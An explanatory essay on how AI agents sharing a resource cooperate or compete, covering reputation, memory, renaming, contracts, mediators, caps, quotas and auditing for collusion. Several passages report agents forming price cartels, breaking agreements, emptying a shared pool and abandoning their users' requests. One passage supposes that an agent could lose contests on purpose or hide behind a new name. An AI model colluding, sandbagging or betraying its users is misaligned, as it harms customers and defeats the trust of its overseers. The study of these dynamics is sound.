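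This is closer to a test of cause and effect than most comparisons between models, because the developer changed the training it suspected. But "disappeared" may be too strong outside the Arena, because Opus 4.8 still formed cartels in some of Andon Labs' other business simulations. The developer also removed both parts of the suspected training at once, so the result doesn't show which part mattered. If it was the training against hostile agents, developers face a tradeoff, because an agent without it may be easier for rivals to exploit.

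The rivals an agent trains against can matter as much as its reward. In Tran and Yu's pricing experiment, one version of the model kept its prices high even with a partner that would never retaliate. An agent could also learn to grab from partners that never objected, and then do the same to agents that were willing to share.

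## What changes when no reputation lasts?

In most of the experiments so far, agents kept the same partners until the game ended, so an agent could at least respond when a partner grabbed resources. Many working agents will instead finish one task and start another with new partners. If those partners have no information about the earlier task, an agent that grabbed resources during it faces no consequences once it ends.

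### Memory, identity and records

Reputation depends on a memory of earlier dealings, an identity that others recognise, and a record that strangers can read. AI agents may lack any of these. Suppose one of the two engineers' agents emptied the shared budget in March. The other agent can retaliate in April only if it remembers this, whether or not the first agent does. A language-model agent usually starts a task with only its training and the text its operator supplies, so a reset erases the memory unless someone has saved notes.

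An agent that remembers being wronged must still be able to identify which agent did it. An agent can escape its record by taking a new account name. Copying creates the opposite problem, because many agents can then share one name. If one copy takes too much of a shared resource and rivals then distrust every copy, the innocent copies bear most of the loss. An operator can also keep the name but change the instructions or the model behind it, which makes past conduct a poor guide to what the agent will do next.

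A record of past behaviour lets strangers learn what happened to earlier victims. It works only if each party has a recognisable identity, someone writes the entries, and others read them before deciding how to act. People can usually rely on a system like this, but Anthropic points out that agents have no court to appeal to and no colleague who remembers them.

Even a complete record of an agent's conduct may threaten the company that runs the agent, not the agent itself. If an agent cheats a partner and the company then replaces it, the company later struggles to find partners. That prospect restrains the agent only if its training or instructions give weight to the company's later dealings.

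### A new partner in every round

The worked example assumed that the same two agents share 100 units every round. Suppose instead that each agent gets a new partner after every round, with the same payoffs R, T and P. The victim of a grab never meets the offender again, but with probability q all later partners learn of the grab and respond by grabbing when they meet the offender.

A grab brings an immediate gain of T − R. If it becomes known, the agent gets P instead of R in every later round, and these losses add up to δ(R − P)/(1 − δ). They occur only with probability q, so holding back is at least as good as grabbing if

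qδ(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R, or equivalently δq/(1 − δ) ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

An agent that plans to grab until someone exposes it faces the same condition, because each further grab offers the same gain at the same risk. If q is 1, the condition gives the same thresholds for δ as the grim trigger between fixed partners. If q is 0, no δ below 1 sustains restraint.

| Prize after each round | (T − R)/(R − P) | Lowest q at δ = 0.9 | At δ = 0.95 | At δ = 0.99 |
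|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 6% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 100, odds in proportion to holdings | 1.33 | 15% | 7% | 1.3% |
| 100, all to the larger holder | 5.5 | 61% | 29% | 6% |

At δ = 0.9, occasional rumours could therefore protect ordinary sharing. If the larger holder takes the whole prize, at least six grabs in ten must become known. If that prize is worth more than 170, even certain exposure isn't enough, because an agent then gains more from a grab than the 90 units it would lose to a lifetime of punishment.

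The calculation assumes that nobody receives a false report. Suppose instead that in each round 5 per cent of the agents that held back also get a bad name. The lowest q at δ = 0.9 then rises from 6 to 13 per cent without a prize, and from 61 to 94 per cent when the larger holder takes everything. False reports make an agent's reputation depend less on whether it grabs. They also shorten the time an honest agent can expect to keep a good name, so it has less to protect.

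The condition also requires that later partners carry out the punishment. They have a reason to, because an agent that expects its partner to grab gets 55 units by grabbing too and only 50 by holding back. But the record must show that they were punishing an offender, or they will look like offenders themselves. The calculation also assumes that no agent knows which round will be its last and that no agent can change its name.

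### How strangers might cooperate in theory

A known last round should destroy cooperation, even between partners who remember each other, if each is sure the other is self-interested. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, 1982) showed that if there is even a small chance that one player is committed to tit-for-tat, self-interested players cooperate for most of a long game. The number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that does not grow with the length of the game.

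A simplified version of the worked example shows why. Two agents know they will play exactly ten rounds without a prize, and they count all rounds equally. One thinks its partner follows a grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always grabs. If the partner follows a grim trigger, holding back until the last round earns 90 units more than grabbing from the start. If the partner always grabs, holding back once loses 5 units. Holding back is therefore worth trying if 90p ≥ 5(1 − p), or when p is at least about 5 per cent. If the larger holder also wins a prize of 100 in each round, holding back against a partner that always grabs loses 55 units, and p must be at least about 38 per cent. A selfish partner that understands this has a reason to act as if it followed a grim trigger.

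Partners who really are committed can also help sustain cooperation. *SODE* (2026), a study of language-model agents, cites earlier work in which persistent cooperators slowed the usual collapse of cooperation as a known end approached. But a reputation for commitment of this kind exists only in the partner's memory, so a selfish agent has no reason to appear committed if its next partner will know nothing about its past.

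Indirect reciprocity relies on public information instead of the partner's memory. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, 1998) models this with agents that can give up an amount c to give another agent a larger benefit b. Helping raises an agent's public score and refusing lowers it, and agents help those whose scores are high enough. Cooperation can spread only if the chance of knowing a partner's score exceeds c/b. If the helper gives up 1 and the recipient gains 4, agents must know the score more than a quarter of the time.

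This simple score also falls when an agent refuses to help a notorious defector. Later theorists therefore proposed rules that depend on whom the agent refused. Such rules work best when everyone agrees on who is in good standing. According to the literature review in *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), the best-known rules become unstable once agents' observations diverge. AI agents that each keep their own notes could easily have this problem.

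Cooperation is possible in theory even without names or records. Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) showed that fear of contagion can sustain it. The victim of a grab starts grabbing from everyone it meets, the new victims do the same, and the damage eventually reaches the original offender. Glenn Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) extended this result to a wider range of payoffs and showed how a public random signal could stop the punishment, so that one mistake need not end cooperation permanently.

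Contagion works slowly in large groups. If agents meet in pairs, the number that grab can at most double in each round, so starting from one, it takes at least ten rounds to reach 1,000 agents. Contagion also requires victims to remember that somebody cheated them, even if they don't know who.

| Source of restraint | Must agents remember their own dealings? | Must they recognise their partners? | Must strangers see a record? |
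|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation by a fixed partner | Yes | Yes | No |
| Doubt about whether a partner is selfish | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public scores | No | Yes | Yes |
| Contagion | Yes | No | No |

Renaming every agent after each round would leave only contagion, and erasing the agents' memories would leave only public scores. Doing both would remove all four.

### Starting again under a new name

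Public scores deter much less cheating when an offender can return as a newcomer. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed that much cooperation can survive if established players treat newcomers badly until they have earned trust. They also proved that no other arrangement does much better in a large population where players can change names freely and sometimes make mistakes.

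The worked example shows how much distrust of new names can harm honest agents. Suppose that every grab becomes known, δ is 0.9, and an offender immediately changes its name. Everyone grabs from agents with new names for a fixed number of rounds, and the newcomer loses 10 units in each. One such round is enough to deter a grab when there is no prize, but it takes two with the proportional prize and nine when the larger holder takes everything. Honest newcomers must go through the same nine rounds. If δ is the chance that an agent continues to another round, agents last only ten rounds on average, so most would spend nearly all that time under suspicion.

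In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) add that a good reputation can make cheating more attractive. Their model separates how good an agent's ratings are from how much evidence supports them. Higher ratings and more evidence both bring the agent more business, which gives it more to lose by cheating but also more to take. Suppose a good name earns an agent 10 credits per round. At δ = 0.9, its future earnings under that name are worth 90 credits. If a new name is free but earns nothing, the agent would lose by stealing 60 credits that others have entrusted to it, but would gain by stealing 120.

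Gatta and colleagues apply this to blockchain markets, where anyone can read the transaction history but may not know who owns an account. One owner can also run several agents and have them rate one another. A public history is therefore of limited use if owners can keep replacing their accounts.

### What AI agents do with memories and records

Several experiments vary what agents remember or can learn about others. None also includes both a shared resource that can run out and a later contest with one winner, so they show only how much agents depend on reputation in simpler social dilemmas.

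In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had two or three copies of a model play together for up to 500 rounds. The agents kept the same partners throughout and knew that each round had a 99 per cent chance of being followed by another. The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see. The table shows how often the agents cooperated in a public goods game.

| Model | No past rounds | 2 rounds | 80 rounds |
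|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 11% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 4% | 83% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 75% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 66% | 75% | 50% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8% | 74% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4% | 44% | 5% |

Without any memory, six of the seven models rarely cooperated, as theory predicts when agents cannot respond to what others have done. A memory of two rounds raised cooperation for every model, but a memory of 80 rounds undid much of the gain for five of them. Liu and colleagues classify longer memory as harmful in 18 of their 28 combinations of model and game, though some of the declines in cooperation are small, such as a fall from 38 to 35 per cent for Mistral-7B in a trust game.

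Earlier uncooperative rounds seem to be the main cause of the decline in cooperation. Replacing most of the 80 visible rounds in the trust game with invented cooperative ones substantially restored cooperation. Erasing agents' memory can therefore help them cooperate by removing the record of past conflict, though it can also remove a reason to behave well.

Remembering earlier dealings is of little direct use with a new partner. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation among six models in four social dilemmas. All agents were told to maximise their own points. The last column shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation they achieved, from 0 per cent if everyone defected to 100 per cent if everyone cooperated.

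| Arrangement | Partner | What an agent sees | Gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | New | Nothing | 7% |
| Repetition | The same every round | Their last three rounds together | 59% |
| Reputation | New every round | The partner's last three rounds | 32% |
| Detailed reputation | New every round | Also how the partner's earlier partners behaved | 23% |

Tewolde and colleagues conclude that cooperation based on repetition deteriorates drastically when partners change. But the agents that cooperated less with new partners could see those partners' recent conduct. The experiment did not test repeated play with changing partners and no record, where cooperation might have been even lower. The figures for repetition and for the simpler form of reputation are also imprecise, by about 14 percentage points either way.

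The agents had an incentive to protect their records. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gained 1 point by defecting against a cooperative partner and would lose 1 point in each round of punishment. After each round, there was an 80 per cent chance of another. If an agent was punished for the three rounds in which its defection stayed visible, it would therefore lose an average of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points.

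The agents punished defection but apparently failed to reward cooperation. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Mediators and contracts both did better than repetition, achieving 70 and 80 per cent of the possible gain respectively, but both rely on enforcement.

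Gossip worked much better in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, where Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents decide whether to give something up to help a partner they would never meet again. In one version, each recipient then sent everyone a message, in one of five tones, about what the donor had done. When the game had no fixed end, six of the eight models never helped anyone without gossip, but with it all eight helped between 60 and 100 per cent of the time. When the agents knew in advance when the game would end, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip.

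Zhu and colleagues prove that without public information, self-interested agents in this game will always refuse. This does not contradict Kandori and Ellison. If the game never ends and no pair meets twice, the population must be infinite, so contagion never gets back to the agent that started it.

Gossip still worked despite some lying. The researchers added two agents that always refused to help, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers. However, cooperation dropped sharply when agents could send only a 1 or a 0 and nobody had told them which one meant "good". The messages may have worked better than the records in *CoopEval* because they contained a judgement as well as a list of moves. The agents also had a longer future to consider, with a discount factor of 0.99.

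An earlier paper, *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025), also found that cooperation collapsed without reputation and gossip and held with them. Its agents could use what they learned to drop bad partners, so the result doesn't show how much information alone achieves. In 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes found that groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous over several generations when they could see how others had behaved, while groups of GPT-4o agents did not. That experiment is now mainly of historical interest, and Zhu and colleagues note that selfish agents had no reason to cooperate in it because they knew when it would end.

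### What remains among strangers

An agent that learned to cooperate in one group may keep cooperating in the next, even if no one there knows the agent. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of ten agents that played a public goods game for ten rounds. In the baseline groups, where agents saw only the average contribution, the share they contributed fell by about 3 percentage points per round. Making each agent's contribution public offset this decline.

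The agents then played a single round with nine new strangers. Without reputation, how much they contributed depended mainly on the model. GPT-4.1 contributed very little, DeepSeek-V3 contributed about 4 of its 10 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Flash remained generous. Some agents had come from groups with one or two programs that always contributed everything, but this generally didn't affect how much they contributed to the new group. GPT-4.1 was a partial exception, contributing more if its earlier group had public contributions and two such programs.

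Recognising a partner may not help if the victim can't detect the harm. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), GPT-5.1 agents acted as customers and expert sellers, much like drivers and car mechanics. A customer notices when a repair fails but may never learn that a cheaper one would have worked, so q is close to zero for that kind of cheating.

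Letting customers recognise sellers over 16 rounds had small and inconsistent effects on honesty, and no consistent effect on the market's total gains. Customers mostly looked for low prices and did not consider what sellers stood to gain by cheating. All the agents knew when the game would end, so backward induction also predicts that reputation would have little effect.

### Knowing only what kind of agent the partner is

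A name can affect behaviour even if it comes with no record. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and others that they were playing themselves. In the first two of their three studies, the second claim was false. For example, they told GPT-4o that it was playing GPT-4o when its partner was Claude Sonnet 4. The pairs played a public goods game for 20 rounds. Each player received 10 points per round, and the common pot grew by 60 per cent.

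In the first study, telling models that they were playing against themselves had different effects depending on their other instructions. GPT-4o and Qwen3 contributed about 2 to 3 points less if they had been instructed to put collective welfare first. With instructions to maximise their own points, GPT-4o, Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 contributed about 1 to 4 points more. One passage in the paper reports a decrease when both agents were instructed to maximise their own points, but the paper's table and conclusions show an increase.

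These effects were not stable. In the second study, Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped reminding models whom they faced, and no longer asked for their reasoning. The average differences were at most 1.3 points, and several reversed direction. In the third study, four actual copies of a model played together. Sonnet 4 agents with cooperative instructions contributed up to 2.5 points more when told they faced copies, while GPT-4o showed no reliable difference. The models therefore did not consistently act on the argument that identical copies do best by cooperating.

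Names can also divide agents that have no reason to compete. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked mixed groups of agents with a shared goal to agree on a leader or on members to remove. When the agents could see each other's model family, they tended to side with those that had the same label, and the success rate fell from 96 to 81 per cent. They formed similar factions when the researchers shuffled the labels or replaced them with colours. In a contest, agents could easily form alliances based on such labels, although this experiment did not include rivals.

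Rivalry between teams may make agents more likely to cooperate with unknown partners. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) tested three small models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments and hid the opponent's identity in the first round of each match. With two of the models, agents cooperated most in that round when they played repeatedly with teammates and also competed against another team.

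A match could continue for several rounds after the first, though, so an agent had a reason to cooperate from the start. Agents in the combined version were also told to seek the highest score for their group as well as for themselves. Either the repeated rounds or the different instructions could explain some of the extra cooperation.

### When a record helps rivals

A reliable record can support cooperation that harms others. Among sellers, holding back means keeping to an agreed price, and a higher q makes undercutting less attractive. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their findings could be used for collusion. In the vending-machine test where Claude Opus 5 kept breaking price agreements, a lasting record would have helped its rivals find more reliable partners, which could have raised prices for customers. A public list can help sellers even if it omits past conduct, as when Anthropic's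 agents used a listings board to match prices.

Rivals can also use records to decide whom to attack, since weaker agents can join forces against one with a history of victories. In Ke and colleagues' working paper, students at first fought harder against their more generous former allies, which hints that people use records this way. No published experiment appears to test whether AI agents do too. If they do, a strong agent would have a reason to lose unimportant contests on purpose or to enter important ones under a new name.

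A record showing that an agent took most of a shared budget can also show that it is a strong competitor. Suppose the agents that share a budget in April learn that one of them used 70 of the 100 credits in March and then won. They have a reason to distrust it, but they also know that it will be hard to beat, which could make agents that value only winning less willing to limit their own spending.

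## Which arrangements keep cooperation going?

A penalty that an agent cannot escape can make restraint worthwhile even if nobody will remember its behavior. In the worked example, two agents share 100 units and each takes either 20 or 40. The table shows what one agent ends with after a single round with a prize of 100, before any penalty.

| Who gets the prize | Partner holds back: hold back, grab | Partner grabs: hold back, grab | Penalty must exceed |
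|---|---|---|---|
| The larger holder | 115, 170 | 50, 105 | 55 |
| Either, with odds in proportion to holdings | 115, 128.3 | 91.7, 105 | 13.3 |
| Both, in an equal split agreed beforehand | 115, 120 | 100, 105 | 5 |

When the agent that holds more takes the whole prize, an agent gains 55 units by grabbing, whatever its partner does. A binding penalty above 55 units for grabbing therefore makes restraint the best choice, even in a single round. If the agents first agree to split the prize equally, each gets 50 units regardless of how much it holds. An agent then gains 5 units by grabbing, so a penalty above 5 is enough.

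These figures assume that the enforcer catches every grab. If it catches only half, the penalties must double to 110 and 10. A penalty also can't exceed what the agent has. An agent that grabs alone and wins ends with 170 units, so even a penalty of all 170 deters it only if the enforcer catches at least 32 per cent of grabs. If the prize is split, catching about 4 per cent is enough.

If an agent values only winning, disqualification would deter it where a fine would not, because disqualification turns a certain win into a certain loss.

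### Contracts and mediators

A contract is an agreement enforced by something other than the agents' goodwill. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts in a two-player board game. To enter a square, a player gives up a chip of the same colour, and on many boards a player needs colours that only the other has. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, plus 5 for each remaining chip. Players could promise to use their own chips for each other's moves, but without a contract they failed to keep 32 per cent of these promises on average, ranging from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B.

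The contracts worked as follows:

1. The players negotiated for up to eight turns over which squares each would pay for.
2. A separate language model wrote the terms as structured data, and both players had to accept them.
3. The game then transferred the chips automatically. A player that could not supply a promised chip scored zero.

These contracts raised the players' joint score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. In another version, the contract was in ordinary language, and a model reread the negotiation at every turn to decide whether the contract covered a move. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both reached the goal in 79 per cent of games with coded contracts, 61 per cent without contracts and 46 per cent with ordinary-language ones. Both kinds of contract usually covered too few squares. Players with an ordinary-language contract made fewer extra deals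 to fill the gap, apparently because they thought the contract was enough. An incomplete contract can therefore be worse than none. All the models played against copies of themselves, and neither player gained from the other's loss, so the experiment is weak evidence of how rivals would behave.

A mediator chooses actions for the agents that delegate to it, following a plan that everyone can read in advance. In the worked example, the mediator could hold back if both agents delegate and grab on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. In the winner-take-all version, each agent gets 115 if both delegate. An agent that refuses and grabs gets 105, because the mediator then grabs for its partner instead of holding back. Refusing lowers the agent's payoff by 10 units with or without a prize. A mediator therefore works without a fine or a later round, although it can't help two agents that care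 only about their chance of winning.

Tewolde and colleagues found that contracts and mediators supported more cooperation than repetition or reputation. They let the agents design both. Each agent proposed a version, the agents voted, and the most popular proposal took effect. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. But GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. In theory, agents can remain stuck if each expects the others to reject every proposal.

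The researchers' own software enforced these agreements. Whether anyone can do the same elsewhere depends on who controls the resource. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share agreed rules, or agents meet in the open without a central authority. The two engineers' company is in the first setting, so it can block a request for credits. Agents from different companies could leave a deposit with a platform they all use. If an agent loses its deposit when it grabs, a deposit of more than 55 units has the same effect as a fine, even for an agent that nobody has met before. Without a central authority, there may be nobody to hold the deposit.

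Leaving punishment to the agents is less promising. In the 2025 public goods experiment described earlier, some reasoning models avoided the group in which members could pay to punish each other. Borah notes that avoiding it lowered both individual and group payoffs.

Agents may do better if they can write binding rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) adapted the fishing game GovSim so that five agents could propose laws as short computer programs and adopt them by majority vote. The laws could limit catches, fine agents, redistribute savings or expel members. An agent starved if its catch and savings could not cover its needs. With plenty of fish, groups lasted all 12 rounds without starvation in 75 per cent of runs, compared with 52.5 per cent when they could not make laws. This difference was not statistically significant after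 correction for the study's six main comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five agents, the rates were 2.5 per cent with lawmaking and 0 per cent without it.

That harsher version resembles a contest because somebody has to lose. Across all versions, agents often proposed laws that would immediately expel a particular member, but they passed only 1.6 per cent of them. Rehm then put one expulsion rule to repeated votes. Agents approved it 8 per cent of the time when a preview named who would leave immediately, and 55 per cent when it would expel someone only in a later crisis. Rivals may therefore find it easier to agree on how to choose a loser before they know who it will be.

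### Dividing the prize in advance

An agreement to divide the prize is easier to monitor than a limit on extraction, because an enforcer only has to know who won, not how much each agent took. The agreement still needs an enforcer, because a winner holding all 100 units would rather keep them than hand over the other agent's share.

The division does not have to be equal. If one agent gets 80 units of the prize and the other gets 20, neither share depends on how much the agents hold, so an agent still gains only 5 by grabbing. A stronger agent that expects to win 80 per cent of the time can agree to this division without giving anything up on average.

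The evidence that dividing a later prize helps cooperation comes mainly from people, and the two versions of the study by Ke and colleagues differ on whether it makes allies contribute more. The closest evidence for AI agents comes from the study by Wyse and colleagues, where a second kind of contract let players promise each other part of the points for reaching the goal. On boards where only one player needed the other's help, 39 per cent of games ended with a contract that gave points to only one side. Agents can therefore agree on very unequal divisions. No published experiment appears to test whether AI agents take less from a shared stock once they have agreed how to divide a later prize.

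Some prizes, such as having the company adopt one's program, cannot be divided, but the winner could compensate the loser in another way. Tomašev and colleagues propose that when two personal assistants want the same holiday booking, one could give way in return for virtual currency to spend on its user's other requests. Compensation would not satisfy an agent that values only winning. Splitting the reward can also defeat the purpose of the contest. If both engineers' agents get the same reward whichever program is faster, neither has much reason to make its program fast.

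### Capping what counts in the contest

Another option is to keep the prize whole but limit how many units each agent can use to win it. Suppose the contest in the worked example counts at most 50 units per agent. An agent that grabs alone holds 70 units against 50, but the contest is a tie. The gain from a grab falls from 55 to 5 units, as it does when the agents split the prize. A limit of 60 would not reduce the gain, because the agent that grabs would still win by 60 to 50.

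*The Political Hare and the Stag Hunt* (Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) provides experimental evidence on how low a cap has to be. Groups of three Purdue University students played a version of the researchers' earlier game, which alternates between a common project and a contest over shares of its proceeds. With equal shares, a player who joined the project earned 110 points if all three joined, but 40 or 50 if someone stayed out. Staying out earned a guaranteed 60.

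The contest favoured whoever was ahead, because a student's next share was proportional to their current share times their spending. Suppose two students hold 60 and 40 per cent. If both spend 10 points, nothing changes, but if the leader spends 20 and the other still spends 10, the leader's share rises to 75 per cent. The student who falls behind then has less reason to join the project. Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Cooperation under the Shadow of Political Inequality* that this advantage makes cooperation break down quickly.

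A low spending cap prevents the leader from outspending the others. In the model, players respond to one another's latest choices. Without a cap, three cooperating players would each spend δ(F/3 − F/9), or about 42 points, where F is the value of their joint project (about 214 points) and δ is the chance of another round (0.875). A cap of 50 therefore doesn't restrict them, and a small lead can still grow. With a cap of 10, all three spend the maximum and their shares stay the same.

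| Cap on contest spending | Students who joined, all rounds | First round | After all three had joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 64.2% | 80.1% |
| 50 points | 36.8% | 72.5% | 86.0% |
| 10 points | 73.3% | 89.8% | 96.8% |

The difference between no cap and a cap of 50 could easily be due to chance, but the effect of the lower cap is large. In other sessions, students could vote on a cap, and they adopted one about three-quarters of the time. The average cap they chose fell from 26.2 points to 0.4 as they gained experience. Groups with a cap cooperated 63 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for groups without one, although groups that can agree on a cap may be more cooperative anyway.

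These results come only from people, and the contest determined their shares in a project that could not be used up. There appears to be no comparable experiment with AI agents. A company could run one cheaply by giving each engineer's agent the same small allowance for speed tests. The allowance would work as a cap only if the agents could not get extra tests elsewhere.

### Separate quotas

A company can also replace the common pool with private shares. Suppose each agent in the worked example gets 50 units of its own. An agent that takes 20 leaves 30, which grow to 45, so it ends with 65. An agent that takes 40 leaves 10, which grow to 15, so it ends with 55. Taking 40 instead of 20 therefore leaves the agent with 10 fewer units and doesn't affect its partner. If the prize then goes to the agent with more units, an agent that took 20 beats one that took 40.

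Quotas stop agents from using up each other's resources, but an agent may still exhaust its own share to win if the contest takes place before the remaining units grow. In that case, an agent that grabs units leads 40 to 20 and ends with 155 units, compared with 115 if both hold back.

Full separation also wastes whatever one agent doesn't need and another could use. The engineers' company could instead reserve 10 credits for each agent's final check and leave the other 80 shared. Then an agent that was sure to lose could no longer stop its rival from finishing.

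Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, tested a looser limit. Four agents each made one request from a shared 100 units of computing capacity, and the program counted any request above 30 as 30. If the total was still too high, it reduced all requests in proportion. GPT-4.1 Mini agents told to maximise the group's welfare reached an average efficiency of 0.83 without a cap, 0.96 with a cap they could not see, and 0.97 with congestion pricing instead of a cap. Some of these agents had requested enough for the whole group's needs. When told to maximise their own payoff, agents using the same model reached 0.997 without any cap. This suggests that the cap mainly corrected a misunderstanding, but Abdullah X noticed the pattern after the main analysis and treats it as a hypothesis.

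A visible cap can also become a target. Among agents that needed fewer than 30 units and had selfish goals, 7 of 256 requested exactly 30 when they could see the cap, and none did when they could not. With group goals, the numbers were 16 and 2. A short instruction to request only what the task needed reduced both to zero.

For quotas to work, each agent must know which share is its own. In Ezaki and colleagues' two-server experiment, groups of GPT-6.1 Sol agents completed an average of 7.25 of 8 possible jobs when each agent saw a different number. They completed 6 without numbers and only 5.1 when every agent in a group saw the same number. Seeing different numbers did not change the results for Claude Haiku 5.5.

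### Lasting identities and records

If nobody can enforce a contract or quota, agents may have to rely on reputation. Splitting the prize beforehand also helps here. At δ = 0.9, it reduces the share of grabs that later partners must know about from 61 to 6 per cent, so even a record that misses most grabs can work.

Tomašev and colleagues propose verifiable credentials, digitally signed statements about an agent that others can check. A credential could state who operates the agent or how it has behaved. Reid and colleagues count standards for agent identity among the infrastructure that is still missing.

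Credentials do not prevent the copying and renaming described earlier. A valid signature shows that an agent has access to a particular digital key, but many copies can share that key. It does not show that the agent has the same model, instructions or memory as the one that earned the record. Wyse and colleagues use contracts partly because people can start and end agents at will, which may prevent the agents from having stable reputations.

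Tying the record to the person or company responsible for the agent would solve part of this problem, because all copies would share one record and replacing an agent would not erase it. But someone has to check who is responsible for each agent, and a company can still set up a subsidiary with no record. Requiring a deposit avoids some of these difficulties because every copy has to pay its own.

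The experiments with records and gossip described earlier gave agents fixed identities. They show how agents use a record, but there is only theory on whether a record would survive agents being copied and renamed.

### One agent for everyone

A single agent that serves all users has no rival to take from. In the worked example, the two users together get 130 units if the agent holds back for both, 120 if it grabs for one, and 110 if it grabs for both. The prize adds 100 in every case, so an agent that maximises the total holds back regardless of which user wins it.

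Some of the most direct evidence from AI agents supports this arrangement. Paliskara and colleagues found that one coordinator usually served users better than separate agents did. But a full merger may not be necessary. When programmers' agents competed for testing time before a release, Opus 5 agents that knew the order of priority did about as well without a leader as with one.

Agents with a common goal can also need someone to take responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a project manager and eight programmers, all copies of one model, built software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Detecting nearly every case conflicted with a limit on costs. When the model was Mythos Preview, the team's software had a detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than that of software built by a single agent. Agents in teams checked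 the whole system less often and tended to ignore problems outside their own tasks. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and to give one agent the authority to enforce them.

These agents were not rivals, and a leader with a stake in the outcome could abuse its authority. Some of the "kings" in Borah's experiment emptied the shared pool when the rules allowed it. A coordinator should therefore have no project of its own that competes for the resources. Even then, companies may refuse to share confidential plans with it, and a user whose request ranks low may prefer an agent that argues for that request.

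### Telling cooperation from collusion

All these arrangements can also help competitors exploit their customers. A contract that fines sellers for charging less than $2.50 can hold a cartel together, just as a fine for grabbing protects a shared stock. Companies that rig a tender divide the prize in advance by agreeing who will win and compensating the losers. Sellers can use production quotas to keep prices high, and a single agent that sets prices for all of them can do the same without an agreement among them.

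An outsider can distinguish this kind of cooperation from a cartel by checking where the gain comes from. In the worked example, restraint raises the agents' total from 110 to 130 units because the stock grows, and nobody else loses by it. In a cartel, customers pay for the sellers' gain. The arrangements differ in how easily an outsider can check this.

Coded contracts and mediators with public plans are the easiest to inspect. An auditor can check whether a rule limits withdrawals or prices, then run it on sample cases to see who would lose. But reading the code may not make voters object. In Rehm's votes, most agents that saw the full code of a delayed expulsion rule could describe what it did, yet agents shown the code still approved that rule far more often than a rule that named its victim. Ordinary-language contracts are harder to audit because their meaning depends on how a judge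 later interprets the negotiation.

Caps and quotas are also easy to check if the resource's owner sets them and publishes the figures. The agents then don't need to negotiate limits in private, so secret messages about limits are a warning sign. When sellers set their own quotas, an auditor also has to examine what happens to prices.

Conduct records reveal much less, because a loyal cartel member and a considerate user of a shared server can both have a perfect record of keeping agreements. To tell them apart, an auditor would need the record to include the terms of those agreements and their effects on others. A single coordinator may be hardest to monitor, because it can balance the interests of competing sellers without sending a message that anyone could intercept. An auditor would have to compare its prices with those of sellers that decide independently.

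Agents can also betray their users through an agreement that harms no outsiders. In the tournaments on Anthropic's server, the losing agents gave up the programming languages their users had asked for. An auditor can't see this from the terms of such an agreement without also having the users' instructions. It is safer to let users approve the terms before they become binding. An engineer might accept an equal division of the test credits but refuse to let the agents decide whose program the company adopts.
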